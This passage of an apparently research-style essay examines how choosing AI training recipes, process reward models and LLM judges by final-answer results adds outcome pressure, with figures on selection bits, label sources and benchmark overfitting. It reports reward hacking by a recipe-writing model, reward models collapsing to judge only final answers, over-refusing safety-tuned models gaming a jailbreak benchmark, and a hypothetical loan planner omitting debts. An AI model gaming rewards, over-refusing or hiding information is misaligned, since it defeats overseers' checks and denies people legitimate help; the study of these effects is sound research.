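in units of the true standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will appear to be about 5 points better than average and will turn out, on a fresh test of a fresh run, to be about 2.6 points better. The noise makes the selection look stronger than it is.

When all the recipes are equally good, $r$ is zero and chance alone decides which one wins. The winning score still looks impressive. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gap between the best and worst scores keeps growing as developers try more equally good recipes. For 128 such recipes, the gap averages 5.2 standard deviations of the noise. If the developers repeated the entire search, they would have only a 1 in 128 chance of picking the same winner.

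How much of a winning score counts as luck also depends on whether the developers keep the model or only its recipe. If they ship the winning model, the advantage from a lucky seed is real, because customers get the model that seed produced, and only the luck on the test disappears. If they use the recipe to train a new model, perhaps a much larger one, the luck of the seed disappears too. The same experiment can therefore exert stronger selection on a checkpoint than on the recipe that produced it.

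### Seven bits beside a million

Suppose another developer trains a model directly on outcomes, using a million episodes that each end in a pass or a fail. Each result carries at most one bit, so the whole run carries at most a million bits, about 140,000 times the seven-bit maximum for choosing among 128 recipes. A result carries a full bit only when a pass and a fail are equally likely. If the model passes 99% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits. To match just a thousand evenly balanced episodes with a single choice, a developer would have to compare $2^{1000}$ recipes, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

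A larger benchmark raises $r$ but leaves the ceiling at 7 bits. Each of the 128 scores may summarize 10,000 answers, but if the developer's only response is to keep the winner, the results determine only which of the 128 models ships.

Both numbers are upper bounds, and most of training's million bits are surely redundant, since many episodes provide much the same information. But more than 99.999% of them would have to be redundant for training to exert as little selection as the choice among recipes. This is the most reassuring comparison for someone who worries that selecting recipes simply restores ordinary outcome training, and it holds as long as $N$ is modest and the developers use the results only to pick a winner.

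### How many recipes developers compare

Published reports seldom give $N$. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of training the small language model SmolLM3, warns that most reports "only show what worked", so even a published count probably leaves out trials. An article about the playbook, *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, reports the compute used instead of the number of trials. Debugging and ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a recipe to measure the effect, took more than 160,000 GPU-hours, over half the compute of the final training run. That is enough for a great many small experiments or a few large ones.

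*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a cycle of this kind but gives no total. To decide on a data mix, the developers repeatedly trained smaller models for shorter periods, each on half familiar data and half data from one new source. They then looked at how the new source affected training and later performance.

Other developers do give numbers for this stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) trained a swarm of models with 30 million parameters each, every one on a different data mix, and used their results on a set of tasks to find a good mix. Its rule of thumb was five models per data domain, so a mix of 24 topics would need 120. *Olmix* (2026), a study of how to run such swarms, used 128 models to mix web topics and 64 to mix broader sources. An $N$ of 128 is therefore realistic, at least for one part of a recipe and for models small enough to train with little compute.

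These swarms do not fit the best-of-N formulas exactly. *Olmix* fitted a regression to the results for each task, then solved for the mix with the best predicted scores, which need not be one of the 128 already tried. The mix consists of some two dozen proportions, all adjusted to the results. If the results settled each of 23 free proportions to within one of 16 levels, they would contribute 92 bits, far more than the 7 bits from picking the best of 128 mixes. However, the score in *Olmo 3* measures how well a small model predicts the text of the tasks, which differs from measuring whether a finished agent gets a loan.

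Reported run-to-run noise varies widely, so $r$ has no typical value. *More* (2026) reports standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.17 percentage points across three seeds for two models with 7 billion parameters. With so little noise, a one-point lead is almost certainly real. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports much more noise. The developers had treated any difference between two recipes as an effect of the recipes until they reran one with only the seed changed. The scores varied about twice as much as the 3.4 points either way that they expected from the choice of 1,000 test questions.

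The amount of noise also depends on what the developers measure. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), the model's loss on ordinary text varied little across five seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.06. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviations were 0.17 for one design and 0.08 for another. Luck probably affects the result more when developers choose recipes by task performance than when they choose by loss.

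The most thorough measurements come from Chen and colleagues, who analysed 761 fine-tuning runs on mathematical skills. For three kinds of choice, they estimated the share of variation in the measured effect that persisted when the seed changed. It was 0.80 for whether to train on a second skill as well, 0.52 for which skill to teach first, and 0.20 for whether to mix the skills or teach them in separate blocks. These shares are only a rough guide to $r$, because they describe variation among models and pairs of skills rather than among rival recipes for one model. If $r$ took these values, the best-scoring of 128 candidates would truly lead the average candidate by 2.3, 1.9 and 1.2 standard deviations, respectively.

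The same experiments included a clear case of the winner's curse. Among six pairs of skills, the largest effect of teaching order was 6.2 percentage points, which passed the team's threshold for a real difference. Two exact repetitions of that experiment gave effects of 1.0 and 1.5 points, in opposite directions. The team estimates that a reliable comparison would take about four independent runs per recipe, so a developer with a fixed budget would have to try fewer recipes.

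### Searches run by machines

Selection is easier to measure in automated recipe searches, because a program has to follow a stated rule and someone has usually counted its trials, which are surprisingly few.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, gave a system one GPU and 20 hours to improve a small model at mathematics, coding and science. A language model lists the available choices of data, processing, mixture and training settings, then proposes several complete recipes. A statistical model fitted to earlier trials picks one to run. At the end, the system keeps the checkpoint with the highest average benchmark score. Four searches completed 16, 9, 17 and 8 trials, so the final choice in each exerted between 3 and 4.1 bits of selection.

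The winners scored about the same on the complete benchmarks as they had during the search, when the system tested each model on about half the questions in most of the benchmarks. One winner's score stayed at 45.3, and the others went from 54.0 to 53.8, from 40.9 to 41.1 and from 48.3 to 47.5. Small changes are expected when there are few candidates with large differences between them. But this comparison only partly tests whether the winners were lucky, because the complete sets include the questions used in the search and nobody retrained the winners with new seeds.

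*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoSelection, a system that searches for the best way to filter a fixed collection of 90,000 training examples. A recipe is a sequence of operations, such as removing near-duplicates and then keeping the examples most relevant to the task. The system trains and tests a model on each of 15 recipes and keeps the recipe with the highest score, which amounts to 3.9 bits of selection (log₂ 15). Three searches on a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with scores of 42.23, 42.28 and 41.69.

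One of the selected recipes later averaged 41.61 over three new runs, slightly below the 42.23 that the team reports as its main result for the model. The winner's curse would predict such a drop, but the runs had a standard deviation of 0.47, so it could easily be chance. The team also reran four close variants of the recipe, such as one with two steps swapped. Their averages were only 0.5 to 0.9 points lower, so a single run of each could well have ranked the wrong one first. Among recipes this similar, $r$ is much lower than across the whole collection, where some simple filters scored below 35.

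AutoSelection also shows that two searches with the same $N$ can exert different amounts of selection, because $N$ counts only finished trials and not how each trial was chosen. A random search with the same budget reached 39.97. AutoSelection did better because it uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. After three initial trials, it generates five candidates at each step and picks one to test, partly based on what has scored well. Over 12 steps, these picks could carry up to $12\log_2 5$, or about 28 bits, of information from earlier results, in addition to the 3.9 bits in the final choice. The true figure must be lower, since the system also considers properties of the data unrelated to scores.

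*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent AutoTrainHub, a set of written workflows and tools for training other models. The agent plans an experiment, prepares data, trains a model, tests it on the target benchmark and logs the result before planning the next experiment. In one comparison, an agent with the complete set submitted newly trained models for testing 111 times and kept seven improvements. There are about 34 billion ways to pick 7 items from 111, so the choice of which to keep carries at most 35 bits. These counts presumably cover several runs, because each run in the underlying benchmark targets a single test. If so, no one model would have received all 35 bits.

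The largest amount of selection comes from *DataChef* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which does not search when someone uses it. DataChef is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write data recipes. Given a benchmark and some datasets, it writes a program that turns the datasets into training data. During its own training, it wrote eight candidates for each of about 5,000 tasks. If each group of eight contributed only the identity of its best member, which is 3 bits, the total would be about 15,000 bits, all of them now in DataChef's weights.

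The reward for those 40,000 recipes came from another language model, which judged the quality of a sample of the data. Training a model on each recipe to get a benchmark result would have cost too much. This reward is close to approval, since the judgement comes before anyone has trained on the data. In tests on six tasks, the judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with benchmark results. If that figure applied to the candidates for a single task, choosing the highest-scoring of eight would raise the expected benchmark result by $0.59\times1.4$, or about 0.8 standard deviations.

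Despite the large number of bits, reinforcement learning raised DataChef's average score from the judge by only 3.7 points. Most of DataChef's ability came from earlier training on good examples. A version trained without those examples tended to write very simple programs. The researchers suspect reward hacking, because a trivial program avoids the penalty for code that fails to run. A large number of bits therefore does not imply a large change in behaviour, or one the developers wanted.

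The DataChef results also include an ordinary choice among recipes. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, a recipe the team picked at random from DataChef's working output produced a model that scored 30.0%. The most promising of 32 recipes produced one that scored 66.7%, the figure the team emphasizes in its abstract. Some of that difference may be luck on so few questions, but choosing one of 32 recipes takes only 5 bits of information, and that choice seems to have raised this score more than thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning did.

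### What the count leaves out

The count of 7 bits greatly overstates the selection when a developer keeps the best of 128 checkpoints from one training run, because neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $c$, the part they share can't affect which checkpoint scores highest, and the expected lead falls to $\sqrt{1-c}\;m_N$. With $c=0.9$, the best of 128 checkpoints has an expected lead of 0.8 standard deviations, about the same as the best of three independent models.

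Repeated rounds, by contrast, can increase selection. A developer who trains 80 models and keeps one exerts 6.3 bits of selection. If the developer instead trains the 80 models in ten rounds of eight, with each round made up of variations on the last winner, the selection can reach 30 bits. This requires each round to produce new variation and the variations to inherit what made their parent win. Agents already tend to work this way. Yu and colleagues counted 322 times that an agent continued training from its best checkpoint and 133 times that it went back to the base model. They attribute this to the limit of about ten hours per run, since continuing takes much less time than starting again.

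The count also assumes that a developer looks only at the scores. This hardly matters for some parts of a recipe. The system that Liu and colleagues built picks one of three learning rates for its reinforcement learning phase, so that setting can hold at most 1.6 bits of information from the results, however much the system learns from them. A thousand-word prompt can hold thousands of bits. Picking one of 128 finished prompts by score still conveys only 7 bits, however long the prompts are, but developers tend to read what went wrong and write a sentence to fix it, which can add information that the count leaves out.

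In the loan application example, a developer might read a year of rejections, notice that many of the rejected applications mentioned old debts, and add a line to the overseer's instructions telling it to prefer applications that discuss only the present. The developer has compared no recipes, so the count is zero. But the approval rule now favors what the banks rewarded, and every training step will apply that rule.

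Automated searches routinely pass on detailed results of this kind. AutoTrainHub requires the agent to look at 15 randomly chosen test answers after each evaluation and diagnose the main failures. In one search by Liu and colleagues, the system gave a partly trained model 500 science questions from outside the target benchmark. The model got 97 wrong, and the system turned 96 of them into corrected training examples. A list of which 97 of 500 questions a model failed can carry about 350 bits, while the final choice among the 16 trials in that search carried 4 bits.

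There is also the question of whether the recipes differ in the behaviour that matters. Suppose they vary in how often their models leave out old debts, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between this rate and the true quality that the benchmark measures. If all these quantities are normal, keeping the best of $N$ shifts the expected rate by

$$\rho\,\sqrt{r}\;m_N$$

standard deviations of that rate. Say the models omit debts in 5% of applications on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across recipes and a correlation of 0.3. With $N=128$ and $r=0.5$, the winner's expected rate is about 5.5%. If every recipe gave exactly 5%, no amount of selection would change it. A lab could estimate the spread by measuring the behaviour in the recipes it rejected as well as the one it kept, but only if it already knew which behaviour to measure.

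Bits of selection also measure only the choice among recipes, not what the chosen recipe contains. A developer might compare two ways of scoring steps, one using people's judgement of each step and the other using a model trained on whether final answers were right. Keeping the better one is a one-bit choice. But if the developer keeps the second, the recipe also carries information from every result used to train the scoring model, and there may be millions of them.

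## What happens when process reward models are chosen by final answers

Researchers have made almost exactly this comparison in mathematics. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and developers use the scores to train another model or to choose among its answers. The process reward model serves as the overseer, so its standard for a good step matters as much as the overseer's instructions did in the loan example. Because a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem and an expert can check the steps, researchers can test whether the process reward model that leads to the best answers also scores steps accurately.

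### Where step labels come from

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built a well-known early example at OpenAI. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems, one step per line. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels. The researchers then trained a language model to predict the label at the end of each step. If the model gives the steps of a solution probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$ of being correct, the solution's score is

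$$p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T$$

One doubtful step lowers the whole score. Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2 give about 0.18.

Human labels are expensive, and developers have two cheaper sources. They can prompt a large language model to judge a solution paragraph by paragraph, stopping at the first error. They can also have a model complete the solution several times from a given step, then label that step by how many completions reach the known right answer. If $k$ of $n$ completions do, the soft label is $k/n$, and the hard label is 1 if $k$ is at least 1 and 0 otherwise.

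People and judging models assess whether a step is correct. Labels based on completions instead estimate the chance that a model continuing from that step will reach the right answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use the name "process reward model" in both cases. With completions, a wrong step gets a good label if the model finishing the solution happens to recover from it, and a correct step gets a bad one if the rest of the problem is too hard for that model. This kind of labeling is close to one of the forms of approval that Farquhar and colleagues describe, in which the agent finishes the task in a simulator and the consequences determine the approval. In their range of approvals, that form is one place short of ordinary reinforcement learning.

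Lightman and colleagues already ranked their reward models by final answers in 2023. Each model scored $N$ solutions to a problem, and the researchers counted how often the top-scoring solution had the right answer. They used 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each. The process reward model's top choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right and 61.3% for majority voting, which takes the most common answer.

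Final answers also helped determine which steps the human labellers saw, though the labels were still people's judgements of those steps. To get more information from each label, the team mostly showed labellers solutions that its current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

### Two rankings of the same models

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, compared the three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* by training a 7-billion-parameter model on each. The completion labels and the judge's labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, and the human labels came from PRM800K. For the completion labels, a model finished the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer.

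The team then ran two tests. In the first, each process reward model picked the best of eight solutions to problems from seven benchmarks. The other was ProcessBench, in which a model must find the earliest faulty step in a solution or conclude that there is none. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, assembled 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to Olympiad questions, and had at least three experts with doctoral-level mathematics look for the first error in each. If a model is right on a share $a$ of the faulty solutions and a share $b$ of the sound ones, its score is

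$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

so a model that approves of everything scores zero.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the label sources in opposite orders. A developer who wanted process supervision but chose among these three models by final answers would keep the one whose labels came from final answers, which was the worst of the three at finding faulty steps. Those labels required nearly seven million checks of final answers, since each of the 860,000 solutions has at least one step with eight completions.

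A process reward model that judges steps better can do worse on final answers because some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to the easiest problems in ProcessBench and in 51.8% of those to the hardest. Best-of-8 accuracy counts these flawed solutions as successes, so marking them down can lower a model's score. The model trained on human labels caught the error in 38.2% of these flawed solutions, averaged over the four difficulty levels. A model trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of completion labels, caught 3.8%. In the loan example, the funded application with the missing debt is a right answer reached by a bad step, and a supervisor who objected to it would look worse on the funding rate.

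### How much the reversal proves

The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it looks in the table. Only one point separates the best and worst sources on best-of-8 accuracy, and most of that comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math. Without it, the gap between labels from completions and labels from people falls to 0.4 points. All three models also did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2, so a developer who cared only about final answers would have used none of them.

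The advantage of completion labels also depended on the version used. In earlier trials, models trained on the Qwen team's own completion labels scored 65.5 with hard labels and 64.4 with soft ones, and the model trained on Math-Shepherd labels scored 64.3. Two of the four completion-based models beat the model trained on human labels on final answers. On ProcessBench, none of the four scored above 40.2.

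There were fewer than a third as many human labels as labels of the other kinds, and they covered only one set of problems and solutions from a different family of models. These differences might explain why the reward model trained on human labels scored lowest on final answers. They can't explain the order of the other two, because the judge labels and completion labels were for the same solutions. The ranking of those two models still reverses between the tests, as the one trained on completion labels scored 0.6 points higher on final answers but 6.4 points lower on ProcessBench.

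I think the better-supported conclusion is that best-of-8 accuracy barely reflects how well a model judges steps. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *PRMBENCH*, using their own test of step-level errors. Across seven public process reward models, best-of-8 accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, compared with 6.4 for the step-level score. The rank correlation was −0.05, so the two tests disagreed about which of two models was better about as often as they agreed. Seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. But all seven easily beat majority voting in this experiment, so the mismatch occurs even among models that are useful for picking answers.

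The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter process reward model scored 69.3 on best-of-8 accuracy and 78.3 on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds faulty steps. An outcome reward model of the same size, which gives a single score to a whole response, scored 68.9 and 38.9. When the eight solutions came from a larger model, the outcome reward model scored slightly higher on best-of-8, 70.8 to 70.7, and with 64 solutions per problem on a different set of benchmarks it led by 60.5 to 59.2. Choosing by final answers could therefore easily lead a team to replace process supervision with outcome supervision and lose about 40 points on ProcessBench.

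This failure is milder than favouring bad judges of steps. In the previous section's terms, the correlation between the benchmark and the trait is close to zero, so selection leaves the trait roughly unchanged. But developers then choose labels on other grounds, such as cost, and labels from completions are much cheaper than labels from experts.

### Whether the choice or the labels caused the shift

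Zhang and colleagues argue that optimizing for best-of-$N$ accuracy has already shifted public process reward models from judging steps to judging answers. They looked at where each model gives its lowest score, because that score largely determines whether a solution is chosen. Four public models (EurusPRM-Stage1, EurusPRM-Stage2, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B) gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses. If lowest scores were spread evenly across the steps of a seven-step solution, the final step would receive them only 14% of the time. The team's own released models gave their lowest score to the final step much less often than the four public models did.

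The training labels could have caused this even if developers had never used best-of-$N$ tests to choose among models. At least three of the four models learned from outcomes. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B learned from labels based on completions, and the two Eurus models learned from labels on whole responses. At the final step there is nothing left to complete, so a completion label depends only on whether the answer is right. Earlier steps of a wrong solution may still get good labels, because some completions from them reach the right answer, but the final step can't. A model that learned these labels perfectly would often give its lowest score to the final step of a wrong solution.

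A more recent experiment shows such a shift arising during training. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, used only labels for whether the final answer was right to train a model to estimate, after each step, the probability that the solution already contained an error. A preliminary version used the highest of these probabilities as its prediction for the whole solution. The model soon gave meaningful scores only at the last step and a trivial value everywhere else, because the last step alone was enough to predict the label.

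Separating the two explanations would require training many models on the same step labels, selecting some by best-of-$N$ accuracy and others at random, and comparing which steps each group scores lowest. The Qwen evidence compares finished models trained on different labels, so it shows that outcome-based judging is common among them but not that selecting by outcomes caused it.

Choosing by final answers plausibly does add outcome pressure when developers decide how to combine the step scores. They can multiply the scores, take the lowest or use only the last. Zhang and colleagues report that the last score worked best for models trained on completions, while the other rules worked better for models trained on labels from people or a judge. A developer who tuned this rule on final answers could therefore end up ignoring every score except the last. The effect isn't universal, since Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B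 got 64.1 with the last score and 64.2 with the product.

### Testing the steps themselves

Zhang and colleagues propose testing process reward models on steps as well as answers, using a benchmark such as ProcessBench. They also changed the labels, keeping a solution only when the completions and the judging model agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. On ProcessBench, a model trained on the remaining data did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

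The team used the same filter for the models it released. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.6 on best-of-8 accuracy and 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above all three models in the earlier comparison on both tests. A developer choosing among the four by final answers would have picked the model best at judging steps. So the two measures can agree, at least when one recipe is much better than the others.

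Step-level tests depend on someone knowing which steps are wrong. Even the experts who labelled ProcessBench were sometimes unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. The team dropped any solution on which no three of up to five experts agreed, and discarded about 30% of solutions overall. The test therefore leaves out many of the cases where it is hardest to judge whether a step is sound. Someone overseeing business plans would face many such cases without a reference solution.

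Developers can also choose recipes by a step-level test, but the test is then no longer an independent check. Jia and colleagues couldn't tune one parameter of their final method on their training data, which had no reliable step labels. Instead, they tried 20 values and kept the one that scored highest on one of the four parts of ProcessBench. Their method beat the next best by an average of 2.1 points across all four parts, and by 1.0 points across the three they hadn't used for tuning.

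### Learning to judge steps from outcomes alone

Many process reward models from 2026 learn from outcomes by design. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes RL Tango, which trains a problem solver and a step-checking model together and rewards both for outcomes. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses one step-labelled example for every three labelled by outcome. Choosing models by final answers favours this kind of training, which would matter much less if the training reliably produced models that judge steps well.

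The difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which steps deserve the blame for a wrong answer. After their model collapsed into judging only the last step, Jia and colleagues replaced the highest error probability with a weighted average. If $p_t$ is the estimated probability of an error by step $t$, the prediction for the whole solution is

$$\hat p=\frac{p_1\exp(p_1/\alpha)+\cdots+p_T\exp(p_T/\alpha)}{\exp(p_1/\alpha)+\cdots+\exp(p_T/\alpha)}$$

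Suspicious steps get more weight, but every step keeps some, so the early ones still count. The parameter $\alpha$, which the team tuned on ProcessBench, controls how strongly the most suspicious step dominates.

The new method came first of the six compared on a 7-billion-parameter base, both at picking answers and at finding errors. The rest of the ranking repeats the earlier mismatch. SCAN, which uses completion labels with some of the noise removed, came second at picking answers with 54.2, while PQM, which learns to rank steps, scored 52.0. At finding errors on ProcessBench, SCAN scored 29.1 and PQM 38.1. Before the new method existed, a developer choosing by final answers would have taken SCAN.

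Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) obtained much stronger results in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Their model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. It earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, whatever it wrote about the steps. After training on only 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, beating every other trained process reward model in their comparison, including the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter model. Its best-of-8 accuracy, which is measured by final answers, rose only from 72.8 to 73.3 despite the 25-point improvement in finding faulty steps.

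Fan and colleagues also derive conditions under which this should work. Let $D$ be whether the solution is right, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the model's written reasoning, and $R$ what the model has worked out before it starts writing. Let $P_e$ be its error rate in predicting $D$. Then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information the reasoning carries about the steps. On the right, $H(D\mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome before any reasoning, $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate, and $H(D\mid Y,R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain for someone who knew every step label. If the outcome starts as a fair coin toss (1 bit), the model errs 10% of the time and the last term is 0.1 bits, the reasoning must carry at least $1-0.47-0.1=0.43$ bits about the steps. If the last term is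 0.6 bits, the bound is negative and no longer shows that the reasoning carries any information about the steps.

In mathematics, knowing whether each step is valid nearly settles whether the answer is right, so the last term is small. It is larger for AI agents that search the web or operate software, because an agent can fail by omitting something without taking any clearly wrong step. On a benchmark of such tasks, the same training raised average accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points across three models. The soundness of each step in a loan application probably settles even less about the loan officer's decision.

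Even in mathematics, the transfer sometimes failed. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, it quickly became better at predicting whether solutions were right, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then declined. They suggest that it had learned to spot wrong solutions without properly checking the steps. A developer who kept the checkpoint that best predicted outcomes would probably have kept one that judged steps worse than an earlier checkpoint did. The team could reduce the problem without step labels by stopping training when outcome accuracy levelled off and responses began to get shorter. The score did not decline for a related model that was already more reliable at step-by-step reasoning.

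### Rubrics and judges tuned on results

When the overseer is a language model with written instructions, results can also shape the instructions. The clearest case is a ByteDance method from *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which uses final answers to determine what counts as good reasoning. One model both solves problems and writes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding tangents. A separate verifier checks which of several attempts at a problem meet each criterion. A criterion passes only if some attempts meet it and others don't, and if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with getting the right answer. The model earns a reward for the share of its criteria that pass.

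The full method also rewards the solver for right answers, but Sheng and colleagues report that the criteria alone were enough to improve its reasoning. Without the reward for right answers, the solver's reward depends only on how it reasons, but final answers still determine which kinds of reasoning are rewarded. The method automates the third lab's choice among instructions and repeats it for question after question. The line favouring concise loan applications would pass this outcome test whenever such applications were funded more often.

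Some irrelevant criteria also pass the test by chance. If four of eight attempts are right and four meet a criterion that has nothing to do with the answer, the correlation will exceed 0.2 about 24% of the time. Because the criteria are plain sentences, a person could read them and reject the bad ones, which is harder to do with a reward model's weights.

Other researchers use results to compare whole judges or systems that write grading rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) trains three models on the rubrics from each of several such systems and compares the trained models' scores. Its own system led on 13 of 15 combinations of model and metric, and the paper presents this as evidence that better rubrics produce better models. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training a separate model with each judge as "the strongest downstream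 validation" of the judges. It uses a substitute that takes less compute, in which each judge picks winners from pairs of creative-writing responses and another evaluation scores the winners. Both papers compare systems that have already been built, but anyone who adopts the winner is choosing an overseer by its results.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested whether choosing judges by training results finds accurate ones. They varied the format of a judge's verdicts on medical and scientific answers, trained small models on the verdicts, and measured both the models' scores and the judge's accuracy. When the stronger of two judges gave ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts, the trained models scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, but the judge was less accurate in all four settings where its accuracy was measured.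 Ratings produce fewer ties, so they give a more informative training signal even when the individual judgements are worse. A developer choosing the format by the trained models' scores would have accepted a less accurate judge.

The two measures agreed more closely on another formatting choice. Asking the judge for its verdict before its written critique produced the best-scoring models in 12 of 16 settings and the most accurate judge in five of eight. Most of the score differences were small. Other language models supplied both the reference verdicts and the final scores, so "accurate" here means agreeing with stronger models.

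The alternative is to tune a judge on expert opinion instead of results, which has its own problems. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports six rounds of work on a prompt for judging code quality, measured against expert labels for 54 software repositories. Tuning on a subset of ten cases overfitted the prompt to those ten. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric brought no progress on the full set. The only gain came in the last round, when the developers kept the rubric unchanged and had the judge give its reasons before its score. The opposite order had worked best for medical and scientific answers. Exact agreement with the experts rose by 9.3 percentage points, or five repositories.

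## Comparison with benchmark overfitting

A judge prompt that fits only the ten code repositories its developers tuned it on is a small case of overfitting. Machine learning researchers have worried about overfitting for decades and have measured it more carefully than most other effects of the research loop. For process supervision, heavy overfitting would suggest that choosing recipes by benchmark results puts little outcome pressure on models, because the winning scores would be largely illusory and the choice would have done little to change how models behave. Gains that hold up on new tests would mean that the choice has moved the model towards whatever the benchmark measures, including anything an overseer would reject.

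### Three ways a score can mislead

Adaptive overfitting happens when developers raise their scores on a test by consulting it repeatedly, and the scores fall on fresh data from the same source. It happened in a machine learning contest on Kaggle to detect the Higgs boson. While a contest is open, Kaggle scores entries on one part of the hidden test data and shows the scores on a public leaderboard, but it uses another part to decide the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that one team led the public leaderboard but came eighth in the final ranking. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score, which rose to a sharp peak that did not appear on the data used for the final ranking.

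Training on the test task means preparing a model for a type of question without showing it the actual test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) gave language models the questions from two benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, in two formats. In the usual format, the model's answer is the option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Models trained after November 2023 did no better in this format than older models trained with the same amount of computation. When the researchers listed all four options and asked the model to pick one, the newer models did much better than the older ones. Their advantage probably came from more practice with multiple choice.

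Reward hacking can occur without repeated looks at the test or practice with its format. Jailbreak benchmarks give a model credit for refusing prompts meant to trick it into helping with harmful requests, so a model can score well by refusing nearly everything. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes automated searches for safety training methods, which included a check for excessive refusal. On HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, the methods that failed the check closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect score, while those that passed closed 28.6%. One of the failing models complied with only 6% of harmless requests, while the researchers required at least 58%.

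The firm with the loan planner could run into all of these problems. Testing on new applications to the same bank would expose a planner that was just lucky with last year's cases, and testing on a different application form would expose one that had only learned the old form. Neither test would expose the planner that leaves out old debts, because the omission works just as well on new applicants and new forms.

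### Why reusing a test can mislead

Suppose developers finish $k$ models before any of them sees a score, then test all of them on the same $n$ questions. The chance that at least one score is more than $\varepsilon$ away from the model's true accuracy is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 10,000 questions and 128 models, there is a 95% probability that every score is within 2.1 percentage points of the model's true accuracy. With a million models, the margin is 3.0 points. But the formula holds only if nobody designed a model using an earlier score. When developers do that, each score reveals a little about the test's answers, and the information accumulates. For example, a participant could submit 1,000 sheets of random yes-or-no answers, reverse every sheet that scored below half, and then answer each question by majority vote among the sheets. This would get about 60% of the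 10,000 questions right, but only about half of any new questions.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes limiting overfitting by telling participants less about their scores. Its mechanism compares each new score with the participant's best so far. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the mechanism reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. The participant with the random sheets would mostly see the same number and would have no way to tell which sheets to reverse.

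The proof that this works counts bits, much as one can count the bits in a choice among recipes. With a margin of one percentage point, the reported score can improve only about 100 times, so a complete record of 1,000 reports fits into about 1,900 bits. An ordinary leaderboard that gave every score exactly could release up to 13,300. Leaving out constants, the error in the Ladder's reported best score is at most

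$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

while the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow with $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 1,000 submissions to 100,000 on a test of 10,000 questions would raise the Ladder's bound from 0.088 to 0.105, but it would multiply the possible error of an ordinary leaderboard by ten. Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on real submissions to a Kaggle competition. Little overfitting had occurred there, and the two leaderboards did not differ significantly.

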